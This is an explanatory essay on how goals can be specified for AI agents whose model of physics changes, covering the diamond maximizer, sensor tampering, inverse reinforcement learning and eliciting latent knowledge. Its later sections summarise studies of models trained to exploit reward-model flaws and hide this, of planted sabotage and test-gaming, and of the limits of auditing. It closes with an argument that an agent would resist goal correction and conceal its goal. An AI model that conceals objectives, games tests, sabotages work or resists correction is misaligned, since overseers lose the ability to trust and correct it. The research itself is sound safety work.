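The objection is right about hand-written models. Chemists didn't stop caring about carbon when they discovered isotopes, and an agent that had learned the word from chemists could follow their usage. But the difficulty returns in another form when people try to teach a concept by example. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the vault's camera will show, and it may do this by tracking what is at each point in space, with no separate variable for "the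 diamond". The designers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using only cases where people can be sure of the answer.

At least two kinds of reporter would give perfect answers in training. One translates what the predictor represents into human terms, and the other works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They give different answers when a thief replaces the diamond with a fake that looks perfect on camera, since the predictor may represent the switch while a human viewer would be fooled. The training examples don't favour the honest translation, so learning from examples doesn't remove the need to connect a human concept to the agent's ontology. Christiano and colleagues think their problem differs from the older problem of ontological crises mostly in framing.

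They also set part of the older problem aside. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly theft, but they treat replacing its atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years as a borderline case. Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon is a similar borderline case, so even an honest reporter would not settle it.

The critic's proposal is also about how designers should give an agent its goal. It offers little protection if training produces a microscopic goal that nobody intended, because that goal may depend directly on an internal representation of a squiggle rather than on a learned word. If later training changed the representation, the agent might keep the goal, lose it or end up with a different one, and nobody could determine which outcome was correct by looking at how people use a word.

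## How a goal could be written to survive such a change

Designers have to write an agent's goal before they know what physics it will come to believe, so they need terms that keep their meaning as the agent learns. People have looked for such terms in physics, the agent's sensor readings, everyday propositions, computations and labelled examples.

### Physical quantities

Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by promoting compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks any goal based on our present picture of the world could turn out to be undefined in the same way. He argues that the only goals we can program today that are sure to stay well defined are those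 expressed purely in physical quantities, such as particle arrangements, energy and entropy.

Max Tegmark knows of no goal defined in physical terms that people would want an AI to have. A function that assigned a value to every possible arrangement of particles would have to cover more than a googolplex of them (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Most of these arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, so we have no experience to help us judge how good they are. Simpler quantities are easier to define but make no better goals. Maximizing entropy would leave the universe uniform and unchanging, and maximizing consciousness might favour ten billion people in unbearable pain over nine billion happy ones. Humans don't seem to be the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligence with a goal of this kind could achieve it more fully by eliminating us.

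Tegmark's guarantee is less secure than his pessimism, because physical theories change too. He writes that a truly well-defined goal would specify how all particles should be arranged at the end of time, "quantum effects aside". But in quantum mechanics, a particle never has an exact position and an exact momentum at once. In quantum field theory, even the number of particles can depend on the observer, and an accelerating observer should detect particles where another finds empty space. Tegmark also admits that there may be no well-defined end of time. The concept of energy has survived changes in physics better than the concept of a particle, but general relativity provides no agreed definition of the total energy of an expanding universe. Entropy still depends on a choice of coarse-graining.

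A definition of diamond in terms of protons and electrons would suit today's physics, but physicists may still revise their list of basic objects. Arbital notes that people had known about quantum fields for less than a century.

### Sensor readings

A goal about sensor readings, such as AIXI's, survives any change in physical theory. The alternative is to look for diamonds inside the programs that AIXI uses for prediction. In an extreme example from Arbital, such a program might simulate a large universe, find a superintelligent civilization there, and get that civilization to predict AIXI's next input. To find real diamonds in this program, a utility function would have to decode the civilization's thoughts, which would succeed only if the civilization had worked out how much diamond exists outside the simulation.

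A utility function over inputs avoids this search, but it gives a reading the same score whatever caused it. Suppose an agent's utility is the number on a six-digit scale that weighs its diamonds in grams. The intended way to reach 999,999 is to make a tonne of diamond, but the agent could get the same score by loading the scale with lead or rewiring the display. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from repairing the scale. Better instruments would make cheating harder, but the agent would still want a high reading rather than diamonds.

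In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy explained that describing the world through inputs also distorts an agent's beliefs. Such an agent needs the laws of physics plus "bridge rules", which translate quantum fields into the pixels of its camera. These rules are very complicated, but "all the pixels are black" is very simple to describe in pixels. The agent would therefore take seriously the idea that a constant of nature changes whenever its camera goes black, and it might worry about what would happen if someone threw a towel over the lens. A physicist would dismiss the idea, because describing that camera and towel in terms of fundamental physics would be very complicated.

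### Propositions instead of complete worlds

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, questions an assumption that makes a physical definition seem necessary. He calls it "reductive utility", and it has three tenets:

- The possibilities that an agent has beliefs about are complete physical configurations of the universe.
- The agent's preferences are a function that gives each configuration a number.
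- A program could compute this number to any desired accuracy.

On this view, if the universe is made of quarks and an agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to include a beauty detector that works on quarks.

The third tenet excludes some goals that are easy to understand. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for pressing a button on any day, but loses 10 if it never does. A program can search a record of the world's history for the press. If the agent never presses the button, the program will search forever, because no finite stretch of the record can rule out a later press.

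Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to propositions, such as "there is a diamond in the box", and none of these has to describe a complete world. If propositions A and B can't both be true, their utilities must satisfy

U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The agent with the button can now calculate the expected utilities it needs. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, and after one, two and three days without a press it falls to −3.3, −6 and −7.8. Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent presses immediately.

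The formula also suggests a way for an agent to learn new physics without first redefining the objects it values. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to a diamond being in the box, then learns about isotopes and thinks there is a 99% chance that the diamond is made of carbon-12 and a 1% chance that it is made of carbon-14. The original proposition keeps its utility of 10, and the utilities of the two new propositions, weighted by their probabilities, must average to 10. Both could be worth 10, or carbon-12 could be worth 10.1 and carbon-14 0.1. The formula allows either, so it doesn't determine whether the agent should care about neutrons.

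This approach fails if the old proposition turns out to be impossible. If the agent becomes certain that there is no caloric, "the tank is full of caloric" has a probability of zero and the formula gives it no utility. The theory also doesn't explain how an agent should acquire new propositions. New physics might even require a different logic. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, listed quantum mechanics as a challenge to his own theorem because it replaces sets of states with subspaces of a mathematical space, which don't follow the ordinary rules for "and" and "or".

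*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) compares the Jeffrey–Bolker framework with Leonard Savage's older theory. Savage separates the states of the world from the agent's acts, which assign a consequence to each state. The agent must rank every possible assignment. With three consequences and the 16 microstates of the four-particle box, there are 3¹⁶ (about 43 million) assignments, and a piston could carry out very few of them. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework requires preferences only between propositions that the agent considers possible. These can include propositions about its own choices, to which Savage's theory gives no probabilities. Herrmann and colleagues present the framework as a better starting point for agents that are part of the world they model, but not as a complete solution.

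Kosoy's review of Demski's post argues that the framework isn't necessary for solving the ontology problem and isn't enough to solve it alone. A solution would also have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change the propositions' utilities, and then prove that agents built this way behave well. Demski hopes to supply the missing parts from the theory of logical induction, in which an agent may revise its expectations in any way that can't be too easily exploited by bets. But he acknowledges that if such an agent had some reason to delay pressing the button, it could put it off forever while always expecting to press it eventually.

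Kosoy also doubts that utilities that no program can compute are worth the trouble. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and a machine presses the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. This process is easy to simulate, but the probability that the machine ever presses the button is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. Some of these goals also have no best strategy. If pressing on day *n* earned 10 − 1/*n* points and never pressing lost 10, pressing a day later would always earn more.

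### A fixed rough model

To show that the framework isn't necessary, Kosoy keeps the utility function but defines it over large-scale states. Microscopic physics then describes in more detail how those states change. She gave a formal version in a review of Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020). The designers write a rough model that, for each state and action, allows a set of probability distributions over what happens next instead of fixing one. Every hypothesis the agent considers has its own states *s*, more exact rules, and a map ι from its states to those of the rough model. The reward is r(ι(*s*)), where r is defined only on the rough model.

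De Blanc's agent discovers a fifth place in its corridor. Its goal could instead be defined over a rough model with just two states, "at the right end" and "elsewhere", and no fixed number of steps between them. Corridors with four and five places both fit this model, so the discovery wouldn't affect the goal. De Blanc's agent had to look for a translation after its theory changed, but with this approach a theory is admissible only if it comes with a translation to the rough model.

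Demski doubted that human values would fit a fixed model. In the comments on his post, he contrasted the ontology of classical economics, in which individuals value only their own pleasure, with a hippie ontology of good energy and shared wavelengths. Someone who finds value in both has philosophical work to do that may never end. Kosoy answered that humans are only partly coherent, and that an AI should learn how their preferences change over time. She sees no reason for a theory of ideal agents to predict those changes. Her answer is good enough for a diamond maximizer, whose designers can write down a little chemistry, but it is less reassuring for human values, because people would have to hand over a model they are still revising.

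The maps are also a weak point, because two hypotheses can predict the same observations but map them to different states in the rough model. For example, a convincing fake might be classed as a diamond under one hypothesis but not the other. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn in such cases.

### Values attached to computations

In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), the utility function scores the computations that the universe carries out rather than physical states. The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one and chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected utility.

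Roughly speaking, the universe runs a computation if and only if something physical depends on the result. For example, a working calculator computes 7 × 9 because its display would look different if the answer were 42. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform extends this to uncertain cases. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "lit" and 0.1 for "unlit", so there is at most a 30% chance that the universe isn't running the program.

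The agent knows its own source code and, for each hypothesis, looks for places in the universe where that code is running. It should expect to see the inputs the code receives there, so it doesn't need bridge rules. The same utility function applies to all hypotheses, even if they describe physical states in entirely different terms.

Designers would specify diamond using any theory in which it is well defined, such as one that describes molecules. A history containing diamonds then counts as real if the universe carries out the computation that simulates that history. A universe made of quantum fields could do this just by containing diamonds, since their behaviour determines what the simulation would output. Kosoy and Appel leave open what to do if the chosen theory involves chance. They also didn't cover quantum universes at first, but *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian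 Physicalism* outlines an extension that covers them.

An exact simulation of a diamond carries out the same computation as the diamond itself. Since Kosoy and Appel score the best history that the universe computes, their diamond maximizer might score higher by simulating a world packed with diamond than by pressing graphite into real diamond. It could neglect real diamonds because simulated ones count equally, whereas AIXI-atomic ignored them because it thought they were simulated.

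The theory originally had another limitation, the monotonicity principle, which requires that an agent's utility never fall when the universe runs more computations. The principle was needed because the bridge transform can establish that a computation is running but never that it isn't, since a closer look at the world might always reveal it. For a selfish agent, death has to be the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of itself can never do harm. For other agents, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything they care about. This suits a diamond maximizer, because a universe without diamonds is already its worst case. But the theory couldn't express a goal of preventing something, such as suffering, even though people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing.

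*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes this restriction with a more conservative bridge transform, which lets an agent conclude that a program isn't running. With this transform, however, learning more doesn't always narrow down the possibilities. In the paper's example, an agent that knows nothing about a computation confidently concludes that the computation has no connection to physics, but an agent that knows the result concludes that the universe is running the computation. Nobody has yet proved that physicalist agents can learn well from experience.

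### Looking for diamond inside the model

Other proposals would identify diamond in whatever model the agent ends up with. Arbital suggests restricting the agent's hypotheses to a language that people can read, which it calls a transparent prior. One example is a causal network, which can represent almost any process. Its parts have causes and effects, so a utility function can refer to "the cause of this picture". The hope is that the simplest accurate model in a rich enough language would already include diamond as a category. This could fail if the simplest network runs some other, unreadable program.

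One way designers could then pick out the right category is to describe its structure. Arbital's sketch describes carbon as something made of six each of three smaller parts and bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The agent can search for this structure again whenever its model changes, so the goal doesn't depend on how the model stores diamonds. But the description has to be right. If the three parts are protons, neutrons and electrons, it leaves out carbon-13, which has a seventh neutron. If the designers mention only the four similar neighbours, crystalline silicon fits too, and silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by mass.

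Another option is to give the agent labelled pictures of diamonds and have it value whatever caused them. Many things contribute to a picture, including the camera and the person who chose the label, so the agent needs a way to identify the intended cause. Arbital also describes a risk called Christiano's hack, in which a distant superintelligence runs many simulations of agents that receive the same pictures. The real agent could not rule out being one of these simulations, so it might conclude that the most probable cause of its pictures was whatever the superintelligence had chosen.

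If several categories fit, Arbital suggests that the agent ask its programmers instead of pursuing a mixture of them. But the agent must first identify its programmers, which can raise the same problem. For example, an agent that defined programmers as beings made of carbon atoms might be unable to identify them once it models the world as quantum fields.

### The pointers problem

The things people ordinarily value are harder to describe than diamond. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* starts from the premise that people care about latent variables in their own models of the world. For example, someone may want a missing person to actually be living happily, not merely to believe it, even if they can never find out. But people can also want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it's unclear what an AI should do to help.

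Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from many possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide. The person gives low rankings to the worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but overlooks the genocide in the others. The AI may then learn that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. Ranking the AI's actions instead would work only if people could foresee the consequences, and some consequences may not fit into their model of the world. Genetic engineering, for instance, would not have fit into the model of someone who lived before modern science.

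The AI could adopt the human's model, but then its predictions would inherit the human's mistakes. If it keeps its own model, the variables that the human cares about may not exist there. Kosoy's review suggests a solution. People are still learning, so their values must already apply to many hypotheses about the world, not just their current one. Wentworth is hopeful about concepts such as "tree", which refer to patterns that even an alien could recognize, since examining one tree reveals something about others. His later theorem on natural latents makes part of this idea precise, but it doesn't cover everything people value.

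### Learning the boundary from clear cases

*Implications of automated ontology identification* gives a reason to doubt that a machine could use cases people find easy to judge to learn a concept no one can describe. If a method could learn from clear cases of a diamond being safe in a vault and always answer at least one further case correctly, its new answers could serve as examples for the next round. After enough rounds it would have answered every case, including those that depend on what people value, such as whether a diamond that someone has taken apart and reassembled is still "the diamond". It would have learned this from examples that contained no information about values, which seems impossible.

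Critics reply that the trouble comes from including questions with no definite answer. The assumption that the method can always go one step further becomes stronger as it covers more cases, and there was never a good reason to believe it for these questions. A useful method could answer "ambiguous" to them, and the agent could choose plans where the answer is clearly yes.

This seems right for diamond. Only about one in a trillion atoms of natural carbon is carbon-14, so an agent that avoided it would lose almost nothing. Some ambiguities in human values are much harder to avoid. The value of nearly any plan for feeding people depends on how much animals matter, and a cautious planner can't always find a plan that is good on every view. The method would also have to recognize ambiguous cases reliably, even when a powerful maximizer was searching for plans that the method would wrongly approve.

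### One task for all the proposals

Suppose designers want diamonds from an agent and don't know what its model looks like inside. The proposals differ in whether the designers must first make that model readable, and in what could satisfy the goal by mistake:

| What specifies diamond | Must the model be readable? | What could count besides real diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| A definition in fundamental physics | Yes | Nothing, as long as the physics is right |
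| Sensor readings | No | A tampered scale or webcam |
| The utility of "there is a diamond" | Yes, to tie the proposition to the stones | Whatever the agent takes the proposition to mean |
| A fixed rough model | No, but each hypothesis needs a map to it | A fake that the map treats as diamond |
| Computations | No | A simulation of diamonds |
| A structural description | Yes | Silicon, if the description is too loose |
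| The cause of labelled pictures | Yes | Any other cause of the pictures or labels |

Suppose someone wants an agent that models the world as particles to care about a friend's health. They can't define the goal physically, because nobody can write a test for health that works on particle positions. If they define it by sensor readings, the agent has a reason to tamper with the thermometer. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework lets the agent value "my friend is well" without a particle-level definition, but the agent still has to find out which arrangements of particles make this true.

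Kosoy's two proposals could express the goal if someone had a suitable model of people. Kosoy and Appel think our brains contain an implicit "theory of people" that could play the role chemistry plays for diamond. Kosoy is confident that something like this theory exists, but not that anyone could write it out. She is also unsure whether the theory of computations applies to humans.

That leaves labelled examples as the most practical way to specify everyday values, since people can recognize a healthy friend without being able to define health. The examples would be enough only if the agent's model contained a concept of health close to ours. Designers could check a diamond maximizer's concept of diamond against a chemist's definition, but they could check an agent's concept of health only against more examples.

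## Whether a microscopic goal could be found and changed

One way to look for an agent's goal is to infer it from the agent's behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to recover an agent's reward function from its choices. Even with unlimited data, the observer can't single out one reward function this way, because many reward functions lead to exactly the same choices.

### What choices reveal

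Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions these are. Their agent chooses better actions more often but gives every action some chance. This helps the observer, because the frequencies show how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. Suppose the observer knows the agent's policy π, the discount factor γ, the probabilities P of moving between states, and a number λ that sets how random the choices are. The observer can then pick any function *v* that gives each state a number, and exactly one reward function will produce the policy π and make *v*(*s*) the agent's expected total from state *s*:

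r(*s*, *a*) = λ · ln π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ · Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *v*(*s*′)

For example, an agent sets a piston to the left or the right on every turn, choosing each side half the time. It may have no preference. Or it may receive a reward of 1 on every turn that starts with the piston on the left, and lose 0.9 whenever it chooses left. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next turn is worth 0.9 now, so the loss and the gain cancel. Watching these two agents for longer would not help distinguish them.

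The agent's choices leave one number undetermined for every state, or about 10³⁰ numbers for 100 particles with two positions each. The formula includes every solution, since *v* covers every possibility, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also explains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states, where the observer also learns nothing about rewards in situations that have zero probability of arising. Any single exact microstate of a classical gas normally has zero probability. Researchers can add a convention that picks out one reward function, but the convention can't show that this function is the agent's own. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one such convention from econometrics and one from machine learning.

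A perfect maximizer, which never chooses at random, reveals even less. Its choices impose only linear constraints on the rewards, according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A constant reward function always satisfies them, because it makes every action equally good.

Observers can learn more about an agent's goal if they can watch it under different conditions. Suppose both piston agents become less patient, so that γ falls to 0.5. The indifferent agent still chooses left half the time. The other now gives up a reward of 0.9 for a later one worth only 0.5, so it chooses left only 40% of the time (with λ = 1). Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent's behavior under two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough, typically determines its reward function up to an added constant. The agent must have the same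 reward function both times. The observer must also know how rational the agent is, since a strange choice could come from a strange goal or from a mistake.

### Two goals that a piston can't distinguish

The theorem also assumes that the observer can see the states on which the reward depends. An observer of a gas can't see them, and usually the agent can't either. As long as the agent can set only large-scale conditions, its choices depend only on V(*M*), the average utility within each macrostate, so any two goals with the same averages produce the same choices.

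Suppose one agent wants particle 3 to be on the left side of the four-particle box, while another has an ordinary large-scale goal and scores a quarter of a point for each particle on the left.

| What happens | Score if the goal is particle 3 | Score if the goal is the count |
|---|---|---|
| The piston puts *n* particles on the left | *n*/4 on average | *n*/4 |
| A small door lets only particle 3 into the left half | 1 | 1/4 |
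| A small door lets only particle 2 into the left half | 0 | 1/4 |

The agents agree about every setting of the piston and every gamble between settings. Changing their patience or the penalty for moving the piston would not make their choices differ. They do differ when each must choose between the door for particle 3 and a piston that puts three particles on the left. The first agent takes the door because it values the door at 1 and the piston at 3/4. The second takes the piston because it values the piston at 3/4 and the door at 1/4. Years of good records with pistons would not have helped anyone predict this difference, although the first agent never concealed anything.

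Testers could offer such doors in a simulation before the agent has real ones. If they already suspected that its goal concerned one particle in a classical gas, they could identify the particle by asking the agent which half of the particles to move to the left, then dividing the half it picked and asking again. For a litre of air, 75 questions would be enough. It would be difficult to suspect such a goal in the first place, since nothing the agent has done with a piston suggests it.

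### Lewis and natural desires

Most people who watched the first agent would conclude that it likes having particles on the left. The philosopher David Lewis thought that interpretation has to favour simpler answers like this one. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that a person's behaviour fits too many combinations of beliefs and desires, some of them absurd. Someone who eats well and exercises may want a long life, or they may want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. If they were born on a Tuesday, both desires recommend the same diet.

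Lewis's interpreter chooses the first desire because the properties it involves are more natural, meaning that they better reflect real similarities between things. For Lewis, naturalness is part of what makes it true that the person has the first desire and not the second.

An interpreter who follows this rule will wrongly attribute the simpler desire to the agent that cares about particle 3 for as long as both desires fit its behavior. Lewis would rule out the simpler desire because he would count everything the agent is disposed to do, including what it would do with a door that nobody has built. But real interpreters can go only by what the agent has done so far.

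For Lewis, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and a property is less natural the longer its definition in those terms. A carbon atom bonded to four others has a fairly short definition, whereas a friend's good health would have an enormously long one. By this standard, the diamond maximizer's desire is more natural than many human desires. An interpreter who preferred familiar properties, the ones people have words for, would be much more likely to overlook molecular squiggles than one who followed Lewis strictly.

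There may also be no definite goal to find. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 post by Wentworth, points out that a thermostat's goal could be to have its sensor, the room or the whole world at the right temperature. Another commenter replies that there is no fact about what would satisfy a thermostat in unusual circumstances, but there is for humans. An agent that computes an explicit utility function is more like the human in this respect, because the function also applies to situations that have never arisen. People would have to look inside the agent to learn how it evaluates those situations.

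### Asking what a system knows

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a trained system to report what it represents about the world when people can't check the answer. In Christiano and colleagues' diamond vault example, training can't distinguish a reporter that translates what the predictor represents (the direct translator) from one that gives the answer a person would believe after watching video of the vault (the human simulator).

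Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes an attempt to make training favour the translator. If the video shows the diamond on its pedestal, the human simulator always answers that it is there, while the translator's answer depends on what actually happened. Designers might therefore reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or whose answers change more when the predictor's state changes. But a reporter can also earn this reward by making its answers partly random.

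Asking about goals has the same difficulty. If people asked what goal the agent in the four-particle box has, a human simulator would answer that it is to have as many particles as possible on the left, because that is what a person would have concluded. A direct translator would name particle 3. If the goal were a patternless table of scores, even a direct translator's complete answer would be too long for anyone to read.

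But people may not need to know the goal. They could ask about large-scale facts in human terms, such as whether a plan would leave the residents of a town alive. If a reporter answered such questions honestly, people could reject harmful plans even from an agent whose goal they could never understand. Honest answers about ordinary consequences are therefore more useful than a full translation of the agent's values, and perhaps easier to get.

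### Searching for hidden objectives

Several groups have tested whether people can find an objective hidden in a language model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 such flaws, such as a supposed preference for answers that recommend films. Further training taught it to exploit most of them and then to conceal that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes this design and repeats it with a simpler method. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that searched the original model found its objective.

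The replicated model also exploited flaws that it had read about but never practised exploiting, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. It almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Two tricks that had occasionally worked on the original model nearly always failed on the replicated one. On the original, having the model write the user's next message revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%.

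The researchers examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They found a clue in one feature, which was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimal places or recommended films. In the model's original version, the same feature had responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry. Sheshadri and colleagues were not sure that finding this feature would have led a team to the objective.

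*AuditBench* covers 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and replaces the human teams with another language model as the investigator. After each investigation, the investigator makes ten guesses, and a judge decides whether any of them is right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had the model under investigation continue a wide variety of plain texts, raised this to 58%. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and then been penalized for confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

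The investigator often had the evidence but missed its meaning. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues write that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one among so many.

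This matters for microscopic goals because all the objectives in these experiments fit into a short sentence of ordinary English. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user, defending the dignity of inanimate objects and quietly favouring Russia's interests. An investigator that has read a great deal of human writing can think of such objectives. If a system valued one particular molecule, chemists could write its formula on a single line. But by a common rough estimate, there are 10⁶⁰ possible small molecules of the kind used as drugs, so ten guesses would be very unlikely to include the right one without a clue from inside the network.

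Current auditing methods also seem to depend on how much a model puts into words. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested 163 clinical models with planted race, gender or age biases. Audits from the outside tended to be more successful when the models verbalized their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. A model with a squiggle goal might have no words for it, but could still write revealing things about its plans.

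Auditors can also look for odd behaviour without a particular hypothesis. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Anthropic's model Claude to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each of these models and for each of two harmless ones. A researcher who reviewed the results correctly identified all five models within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence in single conversations got lost among thousands of others. Many of the incriminating conversations had high scores for bizarre behaviour. An agent that arranged atoms for no apparent reason might stand out in the same way, but a diamond maximizer working at a diamond factory would not.

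Developers already rely on such methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The argument is based partly on audits, and partly on experience with earlier models and how the company trained the current ones. The company lists as one limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

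In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe was low. Their best guess was that it was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They considered the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of its report. Neither Anthropic nor the reviewers were discussing microscopic goals, but if auditors can't confidently rule out misaligned goals that have everyday names, they have even less basis for ruling out a microscopic goal that has no such name.

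### How alien the concepts might be

The value of better tools depends on whether a system's concepts translate into human ones at all. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least where it matters, and that this one difference would explain most of their disagreements. As evidence, he quotes a 2022 list in which Yudkowsky called an AI's thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

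Wentworth argues that if human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's terms, the AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what they meant. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would care about its own concept of humans, and might replace us with something that fitted this concept but needed fewer resources. Interpretability tools would find only rough correlations that broke down in new situations. He would then consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He thinks there is perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right about this. If Yudkowsky is wrong, Wentworth expects most human concepts to have fairly short translations, in which case all these methods could work.

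Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is less extreme than the position Wentworth attributed to him. He expects an AI's concepts to match ours noticeably in what he calls the purely predictive aspects of the natural world, and would not be surprised if it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects a worse match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the worst for reflective concepts such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the mind using them. He considers human values heavily reflective. He also doubts that present training methods could reliably aim an AI at an intended goal even if a good translation existed, and guesses that more of the disagreement is about this.

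Wentworth doubted that last point, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim an AI reliably either. Another commenter questioned whether reflective concepts would be missing. An AI that predicts people has to model what they want, so it should represent human values fairly explicitly, though it wouldn't have to share them.

Wentworth also offered an extreme case, an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model would contain people, since it would simulate every particle in them, but its reasoning would never use the concept of a person. When someone objected that such an AI could discuss human concepts if asked, Wentworth answered that it could do so without using them, by calculating which sounds from its loudspeaker would achieve its goal. The case shows that fluent conversation doesn't prove that a system thinks in our terms. The computation would be impossibly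 large, so the case is not a realistic forecast, as Wentworth agrees.

Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to match ours best for facts about atoms, so people might recognize a goal about carbon bonds inside an AI more easily than they could find a good representation of human values to replace it with. The networks trained on atoms and molecules support this only weakly, since their representations agreed more about whole structures than about single atoms. Goals about one labelled particle or a patternless table are hard to read for other reasons. For example, an AI could share all our concepts of physics and still have a table too long for anyone to interpret.

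### Replacing the goal and keeping the knowledge

If people found an unwanted goal, they would want to replace it without destroying what the system had learned. In 2022, Wentworth proposed a way to do this called retargeting the search. He supposes that training will tend to produce a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for plans to achieve it, much as a navigation program takes a destination. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the system's world model will also contain concepts close to those that people would use to state a better goal. Researchers would find the search process and the input where it takes its goal, then connect that input to one of those concepts.

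Changing the agent's goal replaces the utility function U in the formula for expected utility and leaves the probabilities P unchanged. A diamond maximizer given a new goal would know as much about furnaces and electricity as before, but would use them for something else.

The researchers would need to know where the system stores the old goal and to recognize the concept that replaces it, but they would not need to understand the old goal. If the method works, a goal of making squiggles that no chemist could make sense of would be no harder to overwrite than the goal of winning at chess. Its strangeness would mainly make it harder to notice.

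However, the system may not have a separate goal to replace. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* notes that a network need not represent its goals as explicit objects in its parameters. An agent that has simply learned to always push the piston left has a habit but no component that represents particle 3. A large system might consist of many such habits and some planning.

The old goal may also have shaped the agent's world model, which was Soto's reason for questioning Wentworth about squiggles. A diamond maximizer has little reason to learn which of its factory's fumes are poisonous. If its goal is then changed to keeping the workers healthy, its model will lack some of the information it needs. It could learn the rest, but perhaps only after some accidents.

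Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Their network steered a simulated mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. The researchers found eleven channels, or groups of numbers inside the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. They could partly control where the mouse went by editing these channels.

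It isn't clear that this changed a goal. If the channels represent where the cheese is, the edit may have given the network a false belief while leaving its goal intact. Retargeting in Wentworth's sense would make the mouse look for something else while the network still represented the cheese's location correctly. The experiment also left the mouse's attraction to the corner in place. It does show that researchers can find and use a part of a network that guides its behaviour, at least when they already know what to look for. Here they were looking for the cheese's position, a large-scale fact visible on the screen.

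### Why an agent might resist correction

An agent that can foresee a change to its goal will judge the change by its current goal. Suppose the diamond maximizer expects to make 1,000 tonnes of diamond if nobody interferes, and 10 tonnes if its operators give it a different goal. The change would mean 990 fewer tonnes, so the agent has a reason to prevent it by any means that would reduce its output by less than that. It may also have a reason to hide its goal until nobody can correct it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with almost any goal would try to protect that goal.

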